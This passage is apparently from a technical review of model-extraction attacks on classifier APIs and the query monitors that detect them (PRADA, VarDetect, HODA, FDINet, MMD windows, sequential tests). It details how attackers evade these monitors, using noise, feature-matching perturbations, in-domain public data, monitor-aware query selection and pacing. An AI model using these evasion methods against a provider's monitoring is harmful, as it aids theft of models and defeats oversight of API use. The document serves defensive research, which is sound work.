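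The absence of false alarms in 960 benign windows is also weaker evidence than it looks. The windows come from only 24 independent weeks, and Khilar calculates that the result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 12%. The comparison of directions does not apply to an attacker with one account, because it needs other accounts that deviate in the same way.

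## Adding noise so that distances between queries look natural

Besides surrounding attack queries with cover queries, an attacker can alter the attack queries themselves, which takes no extra queries if it works. Researchers have tested random noise, different step sizes, and small changes computed to mislead one particular monitor. Random noise works poorly against PRADA, which tests whether the distances between an account's queries follow a normal distribution.

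### Why the distances pile up at one value

Take a digit image of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. An attacker makes a new image, the child, by shifting every pixel of an earlier one, the parent, up or down by $\lambda = 64/255 \approx 0.251$. The direction of each shift makes no difference to the distance, so the child lies at

$$\sqrt{784\,\lambda^2} = 28 \times 0.251 \approx 7.03$$

from its parent, whichever digit it shows. Natural digits have no such common distance, because some have a near twin among the earlier queries and others don't.

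Actual distances are shorter because the attacker has to clip any change that would push a pixel out of range, such as darkening a black one. Juuti and colleagues used pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles the unclipped distance to 14.1. They measured an average distance of 9.2 for one-step perturbations of this size, and 9.3 when they split the change into 11 smaller steps. Clipping removes more from some images than from others, so the peak has some width. It was still narrow enough for PRADA to catch an attack with this step size on a digit classifier after 100 natural images and 30 synthetic ones.

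The arithmetic gives the distance to the parent, but PRADA records the distance to the nearest stored query of the same predicted class, which may not be the parent. If the perturbation changes the victim's label, PRADA compares the child with images of another class. PRADA may also have left the parent out of its pruned set. And if an attacker makes several children from one parent, two of them can lie closer to each other than to the parent if they change in the same direction on more than three quarters of the pixels. Accordingly, Juuti and colleagues' histograms of attack streams have spikes at several distances.

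Now suppose the attacker adds random noise to each pixel of the child, independently and with standard deviation $\sigma$. Ignoring clipping, the squared distance to the parent averages $784(\lambda^2 + \sigma^2)$. The distance itself is therefore close to

$$28\sqrt{\lambda^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad \text{with a standard deviation of about} \quad \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda^2 + \sigma^2/2}{\lambda^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

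The second expression never exceeds $\sigma$, because the random contributions of 784 pixels largely average out.

| Noise per pixel ($\sigma$) | Centre of the peak | Standard deviation of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.03 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 7.56 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 9.92 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 15.66 | 0.39 |

Noise of fixed strength shifts the peak but hardly widens it. When the noise is as strong as the perturbation, the peak moves by almost three units and widens by about a fifth of a unit.

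Noise also makes natural images' distances to their nearest earlier queries more alike. If two digits lie 5 and 8 from their nearest earlier queries, noise of strength 0.25 adds about 49 to both squared distances. The new distances are about 8.6 and 10.6, so the gap shrinks from 3 to about 2. Stronger noise narrows it further.

Juuti and colleagues tried to build cover queries from noise. The distances for both pure noise and natural images with added noise formed a second peak, well apart from that of the attack queries. They then kept only noisy images whose distances fell within one or two standard deviations of the mean. But the underlying natural image influenced the distance too much unless the noise was strong enough to hide it, which made the image effectively pure noise. Finally, they sent an image only if $W$, PRADA's measure of how normal the distances look, stayed above the threshold.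 After about 50 images, they had to try thousands of candidates to find one more that qualified.

One attack passed PRADA undisguised, apparently by luck. On road signs, the variant that steps towards randomly chosen classes, with the same large step of 64/255, produced distances that fit the natural distribution. PRADA did not detect it at thresholds of 0.87 and 0.90. At 0.94 it raised an alarm after 440 queries, 430 of them natural, but that threshold produces many false alarms for customers who photograph the same sign repeatedly.

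The large step passed PRADA, but how much the attacker loses by using it depends on the goal. After 110,880 queries, the surrogate reached 47.6% agreement with the victim, compared with 62.5% for an attack that made smaller random changes to colours. PRADA caught the colour attack at every threshold. But adversarial examples made with the large-step surrogate made the victim predict a chosen wrong class 84.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the colour attack.

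### Synthetic images that look too regular

PRADA's weakness to synthetic images is clearest in *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020), which aims to copy a classifier without any natural data and was not designed for evasion. The attacker starts each image as random noise, picks a random set of class probabilities, and adjusts the image in 30 small steps until the surrogate's output matches those probabilities. The attacker then sends the images to the victim, trains the surrogate on the answers, and uses the improved surrogate to make a new batch. People can't recognise anything in the resulting images.

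Yuan and colleagues ran PRADA on 300,000 such images from the first five rounds of an attack on a digit classifier, and it flagged none of them. They explain that the images start as Gaussian noise, so the distances between them are "too small to be detected by PRADA". They don't report the threshold or the values of $W$.

That can't be right as stated, because PRADA's result doesn't depend on the scale of the distances. $W$ is a squared correlation, so halving every distance leaves it unchanged. PRADA sets its cut-offs for outliers and for pruning from the mean and standard deviation of the distances, so these cut-offs shrink too.

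The shape of the distance distribution explains this better. Thirty steps with the step size that Yuan and colleagues used move a pixel by roughly 0.3 at most, while the starting noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the images remain mostly noise. Two independent noise images of 784 pixels lie about $\sqrt{2 \times 784} \approx 39.6$ apart, with a standard deviation of about 1, and the distances follow a nearly normal curve. Taking the distance to the nearest of many earlier images shifts and skews this curve somewhat, but apparently not enough to raise an alarm. Juuti and colleagues had counted streams of random-pixel images as benign and chosen a threshold at which these raised no alarms, so an attack made of near-noise images passes too.

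In the test, PRADA examined only 300,000 of the around 120 million queries that Yuan and colleagues give for the full attack on digits. Their total is consistent with 200 rounds of 60,000 images, with each image sent once in each of ten training passes. They also describe adding flips, shifts and noise to the images during training. If the attacker sends these altered copies to the victim, some will lie at nearly fixed distances from their originals and could produce the peak that PRADA detects. The 300,000 queries probably didn't include such copies.

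PRADA also missed most batches of generated images in a later comparison. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested it on four image classifiers with batches of 500 queries. PRADA caught 97% to 100% of the batches from two perturbation attacks, but only 1% to 34% from two other attacks that generate all their images. Its false-positive rate ranged from 1% to 36%, so on some classifiers the generated images raised alarms no more often than benign ones. The paper's own monitor, FDINet, caught 97.4% to 100% of the generated batches with only 50 queries in each. FDINet examines how the victim model processes an image, and images that pass a distance test can be very unusual by that measure.

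PRADA raises an alarm only when $W$ is too low. A two-sided rule also raises one when $W$ is higher than benign streams normally produce, which catches streams whose distances are too regular. Liu and colleagues vary the direction of the rule and other settings in their tests on text. In their main comparison, the adapted PRADA caught an average of 49.3% of windows across five attack shares and raised false alarms on 7.3% of benign windows, a high rate for a monitor that has to check many customers.

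An upper limit on $W$ can also create new false alarms. In road-sign tests by Juuti and colleagues, images from a Belgian collection gave distances closer to a normal distribution than images from the German collection they had used to train the victim model. A provider who set the upper limit from German traffic alone might flag a customer with Belgian photographs because the distances were too close to normal. The two-sided rule therefore needs a varied sample of benign traffic even more than the one-sided rule does.

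### Changes aimed at a learned monitor

VarDetect and FDINet don't use pixel distances, so an attacker has to change the features a neural network extracts from the image. Random noise is poorly suited to this, especially against VarDetect. Pal and colleagues trained its encoder to map images blended with noise to a region separate from normal data, so adding noise should move a query towards the region that triggers alarms. The attacker instead needs to compute the changes from the encoder itself.

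Pal and colleagues tested the attacker who holds the encoder $f$ on a digit classifier. With $\mu_C$ for the point at which the encoder centres normal data, they print the attacker's rule for repeatedly changing each query as

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \lVert f(x) - \mu_C \rVert\big).$$

At a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect still detected the queries in every test, which covered five step sizes $\epsilon$ from 0.0001 to 1 and up to 5,000 repetitions.

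This result is weak evidence that VarDetect withstands such an attacker. The gradient in the rule points in the direction that increases the distance to $\mu_C$ fastest, so adding it moves the query away from normal data. An attacker who wanted to get closer would subtract it, as Pal and colleagues do elsewhere in the same paper when they describe attacks that move an image towards a chosen class. The plus sign may be only a misprint, but if the experiment used the rule as printed, the attack was bound to fail.

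Even with a minus sign, the attack would aim at a slightly wrong target. VarDetect compares the distribution of an account's queries with that of the training data, which spread out around $\mu_C$. An attacker who pushed every query close to $\mu_C$ would produce too narrow a distribution, which the MMD can also detect. Matching the spread would be a better test of the monitor.

Yao and colleagues ran a more informative test against their monitor, FDINet. For each class, FDINet keeps a set of anchors, which are training images the victim classifies with high confidence. It measures, at five depths in the network, how far a query's internal features lie from those of the anchors for its predicted class. A small classifier uses these distances to classify the query, and the monitor averages the results over a batch.

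The attack, called Feature Correction, assumes that the attacker has a few of the victim's training images and a public pretrained network $\hat F$. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to each query $x$ that minimises

$$\big\lVert \hat F^{\,l}(x+\delta) - \hat F^{\,l}(\hat x) \big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat x$ is a training image to which the victim gives the same label and $l$ is a layer of the network. A limit on the size of $\delta$ keeps the query close to the original. The public network stands in for the victim, whose features the attacker can't see. If the two networks represent images similarly, the query should also look more typical inside the victim.

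Feature Correction barely affected the detection of generated images, which stayed at 98.7% or higher, and it lowered the detection of perturbed images by at most about six percentage points. The large drops came from attacks that query with natural images. The table gives detection rates, in batches of 50 queries, for the two natural-image attacks that Yao and colleagues tested, Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief. ActiveThief selects the images predicted to be most informative.

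| Victim's task | Attack | No correction | Corrected with VGG11 | Corrected with ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 80.3% | 51.3% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ActiveThief | 82.0% | 64.0% | 43.3% |
| Skin cancer images | Knockoff Nets | 88.7% | 56.4% | 64.0% |
| Skin cancer images | ActiveThief | 89.9% | 76.1% | 80.3% |
| Faces | Knockoff Nets | 83.9% | 86.8% | 87.0% |
| Faces | ActiveThief | 97.1% | 96.3% | 82.0% |
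| Road signs | Knockoff Nets | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Road signs | ActiveThief | 95.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Yao and colleagues call the decrease for natural images slight, which doesn't fit the CIFAR-10 rows, where the rate fell by more than half in one case. They attribute the decrease to overlap between the attackers' images and the victim's training data. Images that already resemble the training data need only a small change to look typical, while generated images are too different for a limited change to be enough. The results for faces and road signs suggest that the overlap has to be substantial.

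The public network doesn't need to belong to the same family as the victim. Correction with ResNet50 worked better than with VGG11 against the CIFAR-10 victim, a VGG19 network, while VGG11 worked better against the skin cancer victim, a ResNet50. A provider therefore can't count on an unusual architecture to block the attack, although two cases are limited evidence. Even when the attack was most successful, the monitor detected about a third of the batches. At that rate, an attacker who sends 50,000 queries in batches of 50 would have about 330 of the 1,000 batches detected.

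### What altered queries are worth to the attacker

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a monitor for a different attack, in which someone searches for adversarial examples by sending many slight variations of one image. The monitor stores each user's past queries and raises an alarm when a new query is too close, on average, to its nearest neighbours among them. Chen and colleagues found that pixel distance was too easy to evade, because a small rotation or shift changes it greatly, so their monitor measures distance between the outputs of a network trained to map images that look alike to nearby points.

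Chen and colleagues then tested their monitor against query blinding, in which the attacker transforms each image before sending it. The transformed queries must look like benign ones, and the attacker must be able to infer the victim model's answer for the original image from its answers for the transformed ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that their monitor withstands the attack.

Their conclusion doesn't carry over directly to extraction, because the second condition mostly doesn't apply. An attacker searching for an adversarial example needs the victim's answers for images close to one particular picture, whereas an attacker training a surrogate can use the altered image and its answer as a new training example, without working out anything about the original. Extraction queries also don't have to stay close to one image, so a monitor that only looks for close neighbours would miss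 an attacker whose queries are well spread out.

The surrogate can still learn less from altered images. Juuti and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing gradient-based perturbations with random changes to brightness or colour, although they weren't trying to evade a monitor. With about the same number of queries, the surrogate's agreement with the victim fell from 96.0% to 88.9% on digits but rose from 39.6% to 63.9% on road signs. The rise was probably because the attacker's photographs differed in contrast from the victim's training images, and the random changes covered some of that difference. On both tasks, adversarial examples made with the surrogate became much less effective at pushing the victim into a chosen wrong class. Their success rate fell from 28.3% to 6.4% on digits and from 59.3% to 9.5% on road signs.

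Yuan and colleagues tested the extreme case, queries of pure noise. Surrogates trained on random images reached 72.18% accuracy on digits and 11.72% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The team's optimised images, which passed PRADA in the digit test, reached 92.03% and 84.60%, but needed around 120 million queries for digits and 750 million for CIFAR-10. The large-step perturbation attack, which PRADA caught on digits, had reached 97.9% agreement on them with 102,400 queries and 100 natural seed images. Accuracy and agreement measure slightly different things, but on digits the attack that passed needed more than a thousand times as many queries.

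No such figures exist for the attacks on learned monitors. Yao and colleagues do not report the surrogate's accuracy after Feature Correction, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, the attacker loses in exchange for the drop in detection on CIFAR-10. The correction moves queries towards images that the victim classifies with high confidence. Such images usually reveal less about the boundaries between classes, so the surrogate may learn less from each answer.

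## Querying with public data close to the victim's domain

An attacker who sends unaltered public photographs avoids the spike in distances between queries that PRADA detects. That spike comes from making each new image out of an earlier one, and public photographs aren't made from one another. The distances between them therefore spread out much as an honest customer's do, even when the photographs have nothing to do with the victim's task. If a road-sign classifier sorts dogs and bridges into the same class, nothing makes those images lie at any particular distance from each other.

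Monitors that compare queries with the victim's training data can still catch such photographs. Whether they do depends on how closely the public data resemble the victim's domain, and researchers disagree about how close a match an attacker can get.

### Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief

Knockoff Nets, an attack from 2019, requires very little knowledge of the victim. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019), it assumes a pretrained image network, an unlimited supply of natural images, and full class probabilities from the victim. The attacker doesn't need to know what the victim's classes mean. To reproduce the attack, Atli and colleagues drew 100,000 photographs at random from ImageNet, 100 from each of its 1,000 classes, sent them to the victim, and continued training the pretrained network on the answers.

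The queries in this version don't depend on each other or on the victim's answers, so every stretch of the stream is a random sample from the same collection. The original attack also has an adaptive version, in which the attacker chooses queries during the attack. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues judged its benefits very marginal and tested only random sampling.

ActiveThief, which came a year later, also queries with unlabelled public data but chooses the images by active learning. The partly trained surrogate is used to select the images whose labels should improve it most, typically those it classifies with the least confidence. The photographs are as natural as those of Knockoff Nets, but the shift towards uncertain images could make the query stream easier to recognise. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the FDINet monitor caught ActiveThief more often than Knockoff Nets on three of the four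 victims, though the gap was under two percentage points on two of those three.

The table shows the surrogates' accuracy after random sampling from ImageNet. The 100,000-query rows come from Atli and colleagues, and the 50,000-query rows come from Sadeghzadeh and colleagues.

| Victim's task | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 256 classes (Caltech256) | 100,000 | 74.6% | 72.2% |
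| Everyday objects, 256 classes (Caltech256) | 50,000 | 77.2% | 72.2% |
| Birds, 200 species (CUB200) | 100,000 | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Birds, 200 species (CUB200) | 50,000 | 73.7% | 59.3% |
| Road signs, 43 classes | 100,000 | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 94.6% | 88.2% |
| Retina scans, 5 grades of disease | 100,000 | 71.1% | 53.5% |

The resemblance between the two sets of images explains some of these results. ImageNet contains 42% of the Caltech256 labels, and the Caltech256 surrogate nearly matched its victim. ImageNet contains no retina scans, and the retina-scan surrogate fell furthest short of its victim. But the road-sign surrogate came within 3.3 points of its victim even though ImageNet has none of the road-sign labels.

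A shared starting point probably explains part of the rest, because all the victims in the table began as networks trained on ImageNet, as did the surrogates of Atli and colleagues. When the victim was instead a small network trained from scratch, the surrogate reached only 54.5% accuracy on road signs, against the victim's 91.5%, and 61.4% on CIFAR-10, against 84.5%. The choice of public data also matters, since attackers who queried the other four victims with retina scans got surrogates that were only 3.9% to 41.9% accurate.

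### The same photographs against three monitors

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues compared PRADA, VarDetect and HODA on the same query streams. They simulated 10,000 attacking accounts and 10,000 honest ones for each of four attacks on a CIFAR-10 victim. Two were the one-step and several-step perturbation attacks, and the other two were Knockoff Nets with images from CIFAR-100 and from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. At the thresholds used, no monitor flagged more than 0.15% of honest accounts.

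| Monitor | Queries per account | Perturbation attacks caught | Knockoff Nets, CIFAR-100 images | Knockoff Nets, TinyImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 500 | 96.7% and 94.2% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 100% | 0.7% | 16.6% |
| VarDetect | 500 | 100% | 73.8% | 100% |
| HODA, 5 copies | 100 | 100% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| HODA, 11 copies | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PRADA missed nearly all the photographs, and the attacker gave up no accuracy by using them. With 50,000 queries and full probabilities, surrogates trained on photographs reached about 79% to 80% accuracy, compared with 41% and 43% for the two perturbation attacks that PRADA caught.

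The distances still hold some information about the attack. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack stream looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. PRADA's AUC on the two Knockoff streams was 0.857 and 0.766, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but a threshold set to almost never flag an honest account can't exploit that difference. Against a CIFAR-100 victim, with 1,000 queries per account, the AUC fell to 0.126 and 0.277. The attackers' distances usually looked more normal than the honest customers' did, so letting PRADA raise more false alarms wouldn't help. A two-sided rule might, though it would also raise false alarms.

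VarDetect's results depend heavily on the number of queries. In its original tests, it caught ImageNet photographs with 100 queries at a threshold of 0.5. Here it missed most of the streams even at a lower threshold of 0.283, probably because the photographs were closer to the victim's domain. The victims in the original tests classified house numbers, clothes and road signs, which look nothing like most ImageNet photographs, whereas CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both consist of small colour photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects. With 500 queries, the scores of honest accounts varied less, so the threshold could drop to 0.101, and most of the attack streams exceeded it.

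HODA did better because it measures how late in training a classifier settles on an image's label, not the image's general appearance. One CIFAR-10 classifier settled on its final label for 40.65% of the test images within the first 10 of 100 training passes. For most of the ImageNet queries sent to the bird and everyday-object victims, the label settled only after 70 passes, and HODA with 11 copies flagged every attack stream after 100 queries.

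If the provider blocks the account at that point, the copy is nearly useless. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues trained surrogates on only 100 answers and got about 17% to 18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3% to 4% on CIFAR-100.

Knockoff Nets got past HODA when it attacked the CIFAR-10 victim and filled 90% of the stream with images like the victim's own data, even when HODA used windows of up to 4,000 queries. At the same 90% share, HODA detected every other combination of attack and victim with a high success rate once it had enough queries. The HODA paper expects longer windows to improve detection but didn't have enough images to test them.

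### How close an attacker can get

Atli and colleagues built a detector specifically for Knockoff queries that judges each image alone. It is a pretrained network with only its last layer retrained, to separate the victim's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. On new images, it flagged 99% of the attack queries against the road-sign and retina victims, 96% against CIFAR-10 and 93% against birds. It also flagged 1% to 7% of honest images on these tasks. It hardly worked on everyday objects, where it flagged 63% of attack images and 44% of honest ones.

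Sadeghzadeh and colleagues object that the detector was trained on the same collection that the attacker's queries came from, a match that a provider couldn't count on. The objection is fair, but Atli and colleagues also tested photographs from OpenImages, a different public collection, and detection changed by at most two points. Both collections hold general photographs from the web, however, so the test gives little evidence about an attacker with more specialised data.

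The failure on everyday objects looks less serious for a monitor that judges whole accounts. Over 100 queries, the detector would flag about 63 images from an attacker and 44 from an honest customer, each with a standard deviation of about 5. If the queries are independent, an alarm at 54 flagged images would catch about 97% of attackers and wrongly accuse about 3% of customers. With 1,000 queries the two groups would hardly overlap. This is consistent with HODA's perfect score on a similar victim with 100 queries. A monitor can combine weak signals from many images to detect an attacker, as long as the images carry some signal.

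Atli and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker knows the victim's task and can collect unlabelled images of the right kind from research datasets, search engines and data vendors. In the worst case, these images come from nearly the same distribution as the victim's training data. No rule that looks only at the images could then tell the attacker from a customer, and formal proofs of this exist. Atli and colleagues conclude that such an attacker is "virtually undetectable" and recommend watermarks, which let an owner recognise a stolen copy afterwards. They ran no experiment with this attacker, and their argument assumes the attacker has such data without showing that the data are easy to get.

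Sadeghzadeh and colleagues are more optimistic because they think an attacker trying to evade HODA would mainly struggle to collect easy images, which were very rare in all the out-of-domain data they tested. An attacker without images from the victim's domain would also have no normal histogram to match and, they assume, no way to measure hardness.

Their appendix weakens the last point. They compared the hardness of the same test images for classifiers with different architectures and found correlations of about 0.77 to 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 to 0.71 on CIFAR-100. A stand-in classifier would therefore give a reasonable estimate of hardness, but the classifiers they compared all had the same training data, which the attacker doesn't have.

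HODA's false-alarm test is more important evidence. HODA flagged 5.27% of the customers who sent the CIFAR-10 victim photographs of the right kinds of objects from another dataset, STL-10 minus the one class that CIFAR-10 lacks. HODA can't detect intent, so an attacker who sent the same photographs to train a surrogate would escape detection in about 95% of accounts at 100 queries. Raising the threshold to 0.25, the suggested way to spare these customers, would also let nearly all such attackers through.

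So easy images are scarce among photographs of other things, but apparently not among photographs of the same things from another source. The two papers disagree mostly about which kind of photograph the attacker has. For common objects, it seems reasonable to assume the attacker has photographs of the same things, since the STL-10 images come from ImageNet. However, the usable part of STL-10 holds only 11,700 photographs, and the attacks in the comparison sent 50,000. For a task like grading retina scans, an outsider may find it much harder to collect suitable images. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues didn't train a surrogate on the victim's answers to the STL-10 images, so it is unknown how good a copy such an attacker would get.

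### Defending without the assumption

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) base their defence, *MISLEADER*, on the premise that attack queries need not be out of distribution. They reason that large models now learn from broad public data, and that attackers may hold similarly broad data relevant to the task. If so, a monitor cannot reliably separate attack queries from ordinary ones, and the provider has to treat them all alike.

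Their defence replaces the victim with a different model that gives similar answers but is harder to copy. Write $V$ for the original model, $d$ for the replacement and $S$ for a simulated surrogate. Training solves

$$\min_{d}\,\max_{S}\;\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathcal{L}\big(V(x),d(x)\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tilde P}\,\mathcal{L}\big(S(x),d(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the provider's own data, $\tilde P$ is that of the same images after random crops, flips, distortions and colour changes, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much two outputs differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the replacement close to the original for customers. In the second, the surrogate learns to imitate the replacement on the altered images, while the replacement learns to give answers that the surrogate fails to imitate. The provider trains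 three such replacements with different architectures and averages their outputs.

With this approach, an attacker gains nothing by imitating ordinary queries, because there is no alarm to avoid. In a test with Knockoff Nets, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 85.39% to 54.85% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.04% to 28.76% on CIFAR-100. The replacement was slightly more accurate than the original on both tasks, so customers lost no accuracy on average.

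The test probably didn't include the attacker that motivates the defence, one with images from the victim's own domain. The two undefended accuracies, 85.39% and 53.04%, exactly match figures that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues reprint from an earlier defence. In those experiments, the attacker queried the CIFAR-10 victim with CIFAR-100 images and the CIFAR-100 victim with CIFAR-10 images. HODA detected both attacks every time from 100 queries. If Cheng and colleagues reused the earlier figures, their results show only that the defence works against out-of-domain photographs, which a good monitor can already detect. The altered training images are close to the victim's domain, but they are used to train the defence, not to test it.

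### Choosing text queries to pass the monitor

An attacker can query a text model with sentences from Wikipedia, much as it would query an image model with ImageNet photographs. At a 5% attack share, the text-window test of Liu and colleagues caught only 4.0% of the windows that mixed such sentences with reading-comprehension or yes/no questions. When the attacker sent strings of random words instead, the test caught 86.0% and 90.7%, respectively.

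From the same data, the mixture rule gives a rough estimate that Wikipedia sentences lie less than half as far from ordinary questions as random words do. When the sentences made up 10% of the window, the monitor caught only 60.7% of the reading-comprehension windows, fewer than it caught with half as many random words. The same holds for the yes/no questions.

These attackers ignored the monitor when choosing their text. Liu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knows about the MMD and picks queries that keep it low. They built two variants of MeaeQ, an attack that selects useful queries from Wikipedia text, and used them to copy a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One variant penalizes a high MMD when it selects queries. The other, called projection, selects queries closer to the region where the monitor accepts a window as benign.

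| How the attacker selects queries | Windows caught, 5% attack share | Windows caught, 10% or more | Surrogate's accuracy | Agreement with victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MeaeQ | 84% | 100% | 76.38% | 78.33% |
| With MMD penalty | 70% | 100% | 67.43% | 70.07% |
| With projection | 78% | 100% | 67.09% | 70.87% |

Both variants lowered detection only at the smallest share, and both made the surrogate considerably less accurate. Random guessing would get about half of the film-review sentences right, so the original surrogate was about 26 points better than guessing. The penalty cut this lead by a third, to about 17 points. Projection reduced accuracy slightly more and hid the queries less well.

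The penalty also does not allow an attacker to send many queries undetected. If the monitor catches 70% of windows and detections are independent, an attacker who sends three windows of queries has a 97% chance of triggering at least one alarm and gets 225 useful answers.

The 14-point drop in detection is uncertain. In their main results, Liu and colleagues report that the monitor caught 94.7% of windows for the same attack and task at a 5% share, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points over three random seeds. Runs of 84%, 100% and 100% would give these figures, so the adaptive test probably used only one seed. If so, detection of the unmodified attack varies by 16 points between seeds, which is more than the effect of the penalty. The drop in the surrogate's accuracy may also depend on the seed.

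The victim's task made a bigger difference than either way of selecting queries. At a 5% share, the monitor caught unmodified MeaeQ in 100% of windows when customers sent long film reviews, in 54.0% when they sent social-media posts for a hate-speech classifier, and in 28.0% when they sent news articles. News articles presumably resemble Wikipedia text more than film reviews do. The adaptive attacker could choose only from Wikipedia, where few sentences resemble a film review. An attacker with a pool of reviews would start much closer to ordinary traffic, as the STL-10 photographs did for HODA.

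Liu and colleagues call their adaptive evaluation "representative rather than exhaustive", and it covers one attack on one task. They note that stronger attackers could search larger pools of queries, rewrite prompts in the style of real users, or match the distribution of benign traffic more closely while keeping the queries useful for training. They tested none of these, so the loss of about nine points of accuracy reflects only two simple methods, and a better method might lose less.

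## Spreading queries over time

An attacker can also send the same queries more slowly. This takes no extra queries and doesn't make the extracted model less accurate, but it hides the attack only from monitors whose window is a stretch of time, not a number of queries.

### Counting queries or watching the clock

PRADA, VarDetect and HODA all count queries, and none of their statistics uses when a query arrived. If one attacker sends 100 perturbed images in a minute and another sends the same images in the same order over a year, the monitor receives the same data from both.

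Pal and colleagues tested an attacker who alternates attack queries with benign ones, and the benign queries lowered the MMD. Calling this attacker "spaced-out" and describing the attack queries as spread over time obscures that cause. If the attacker had only waited, VarDetect's queue would still have held 100 attack queries.

The text-window test also measures its window in queries rather than time, but the attacker's pace still matters when the window pools many accounts, because other customers' queries arrive while the attacker waits. Halving the pace roughly halves the share of attack queries in each window.

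A rate limit, which caps an account's queries per minute or per day, is the simplest time-based monitor. Any attacker who stays under the cap passes, and the cap can be high. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 queries a minute per user in 2019. At that rate, the 100,000 queries that several of the attacks above used would take less than an hour.

Khilar's monitors use one-week windows. Slowing down seems to help an account very little if it sends only extraction queries, because each window then holds fewer queries but the attack share stays at 100%. In Liu and colleagues' window-size test, the monitor caught nearly all windows of pure attack traffic, whether they held 100 queries or 1,500.

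Slowing down therefore helps against a clock window in two cases, when other traffic fills the window and when the attacker's volume falls below the minimum that the monitor examines. Khilar's main tests leave out accounts with fewer than 10 queries a week, and the paper concedes that a patient attacker would hide below that threshold. However, an account that sends nine queries a week takes more than ten years to collect 5,000 answers.

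Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of window for their monitor, which detects searches for adversarial examples by looking for near-copies of an account's earlier queries. Their best attack set off 97 alarms before it found one adversarial example. They then imagined an attacker who knows in advance which queries would set off alarms and empties the monitor's store of past queries just before sending each one.

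| What the monitor stores | How the attacker empties the store | Cost of one adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| queries from the last 100 hours | by waiting | 9,700 hours, or about 13 months |
| the latest 10,000 queries | by sending 10,000 random queries | 970,000 queries, or about $1,500 |

Without the monitor, the same attack would have cost about $20. The count window mainly raises the attacker's bill, because sending the 970,000 queries at 1,800 a minute would take only about nine hours. With the clock window, the added burden is almost entirely time. Both figures are rather low for a real attacker, who would not know when an alarm was due. They don't carry over to extraction, but an extraction attacker faces the same choice between sending more queries and spending months on the attack.

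### Carrying evidence from one window to the next

A monitor that judges each window separately forgets what it found in earlier ones. If an attack makes every window only slightly unusual, no single window need raise an alarm, but the evidence adds up. Abraham Wald worked out how to add it up in 1945. Suppose the provider knows the probability $P_0(s)$ of a window's result $s$ without an attack and its probability $P_1(s)$ with one. After each window, the provider adds

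$$\ln\frac{P_1(s)}{P_0(s)}$$

to a running total and raises an alarm when the total reaches $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated false-alarm rate. During an attack, the total grows on average by the divergence $D$, which is the mean of this logarithm when the results come from $P_1$. The average number of windows until the alarm is therefore about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}.$$

In the hardest case in the text-window test, Wikipedia sentences at a 5% attack share, the detection rate is 4.0% and the average false-positive rate is 0.3%. Each alarm therefore adds $\ln(4.0/0.3) = 2.59$ to the total, and each quiet window subtracts 0.04. For $\alpha = 1\%$ the total has to reach 4.61, so the provider would act on two alarms within 17 windows, or three within 86. The divergence is 0.067 per window, so the provider would act after about 68 windows on average, or some 5,100 attack queries.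 The true average is somewhat longer because the formula ignores how far the last alarm overshoots the limit.

A provider who acts on the first alarm would catch this attacker sooner, but would also accuse about 18% of the innocent customers who send as many queries. Wald's rule reduces that to 1%. Liu and colleagues mention that a real deployment could accumulate evidence across windows, but they did not test this.

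Khilar concludes from Wald's formula that a small, lasting difference between attack and ordinary traffic delays detection but does not prevent it. The calculation assumes that an innocent customer's windows are independent draws from $P_0$, but a customer with unusual work sends unusual queries every week, so evidence accumulates against that customer too. To protect such customers, the provider has to replace $D$ with the smallest divergence between the attack and any behaviour it accepts as innocent. If some honest customers behave exactly as the attacker does, this divergence is zero and the expected time to detection is infinite.

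Wald's test also requires the provider to know what the attack looks like. A conformal test martingale, which Khilar used, doesn't. Each week the provider ranks the new score among the scores of past windows. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The provider then bets that something has changed by multiplying a running stake by a factor that is large when the new score ranks near the top and below one when it doesn't. When there is no attack, the factors average at most one, so the stake doesn't tend to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%.

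The test is anytime-valid, so the provider can check the stake every week for years and act whenever it reaches the threshold. The 1% limit on false alarms covers all those checks together. An ordinary weekly threshold doesn't limit false alarms over many weeks. With thresholds meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks, a quarter of Khilar's attack-free runs raised at least one alarm within 16 weeks. The detector's actual false-alarm rate was 1.8% a week, which would lead to an alarm in about that share of runs.

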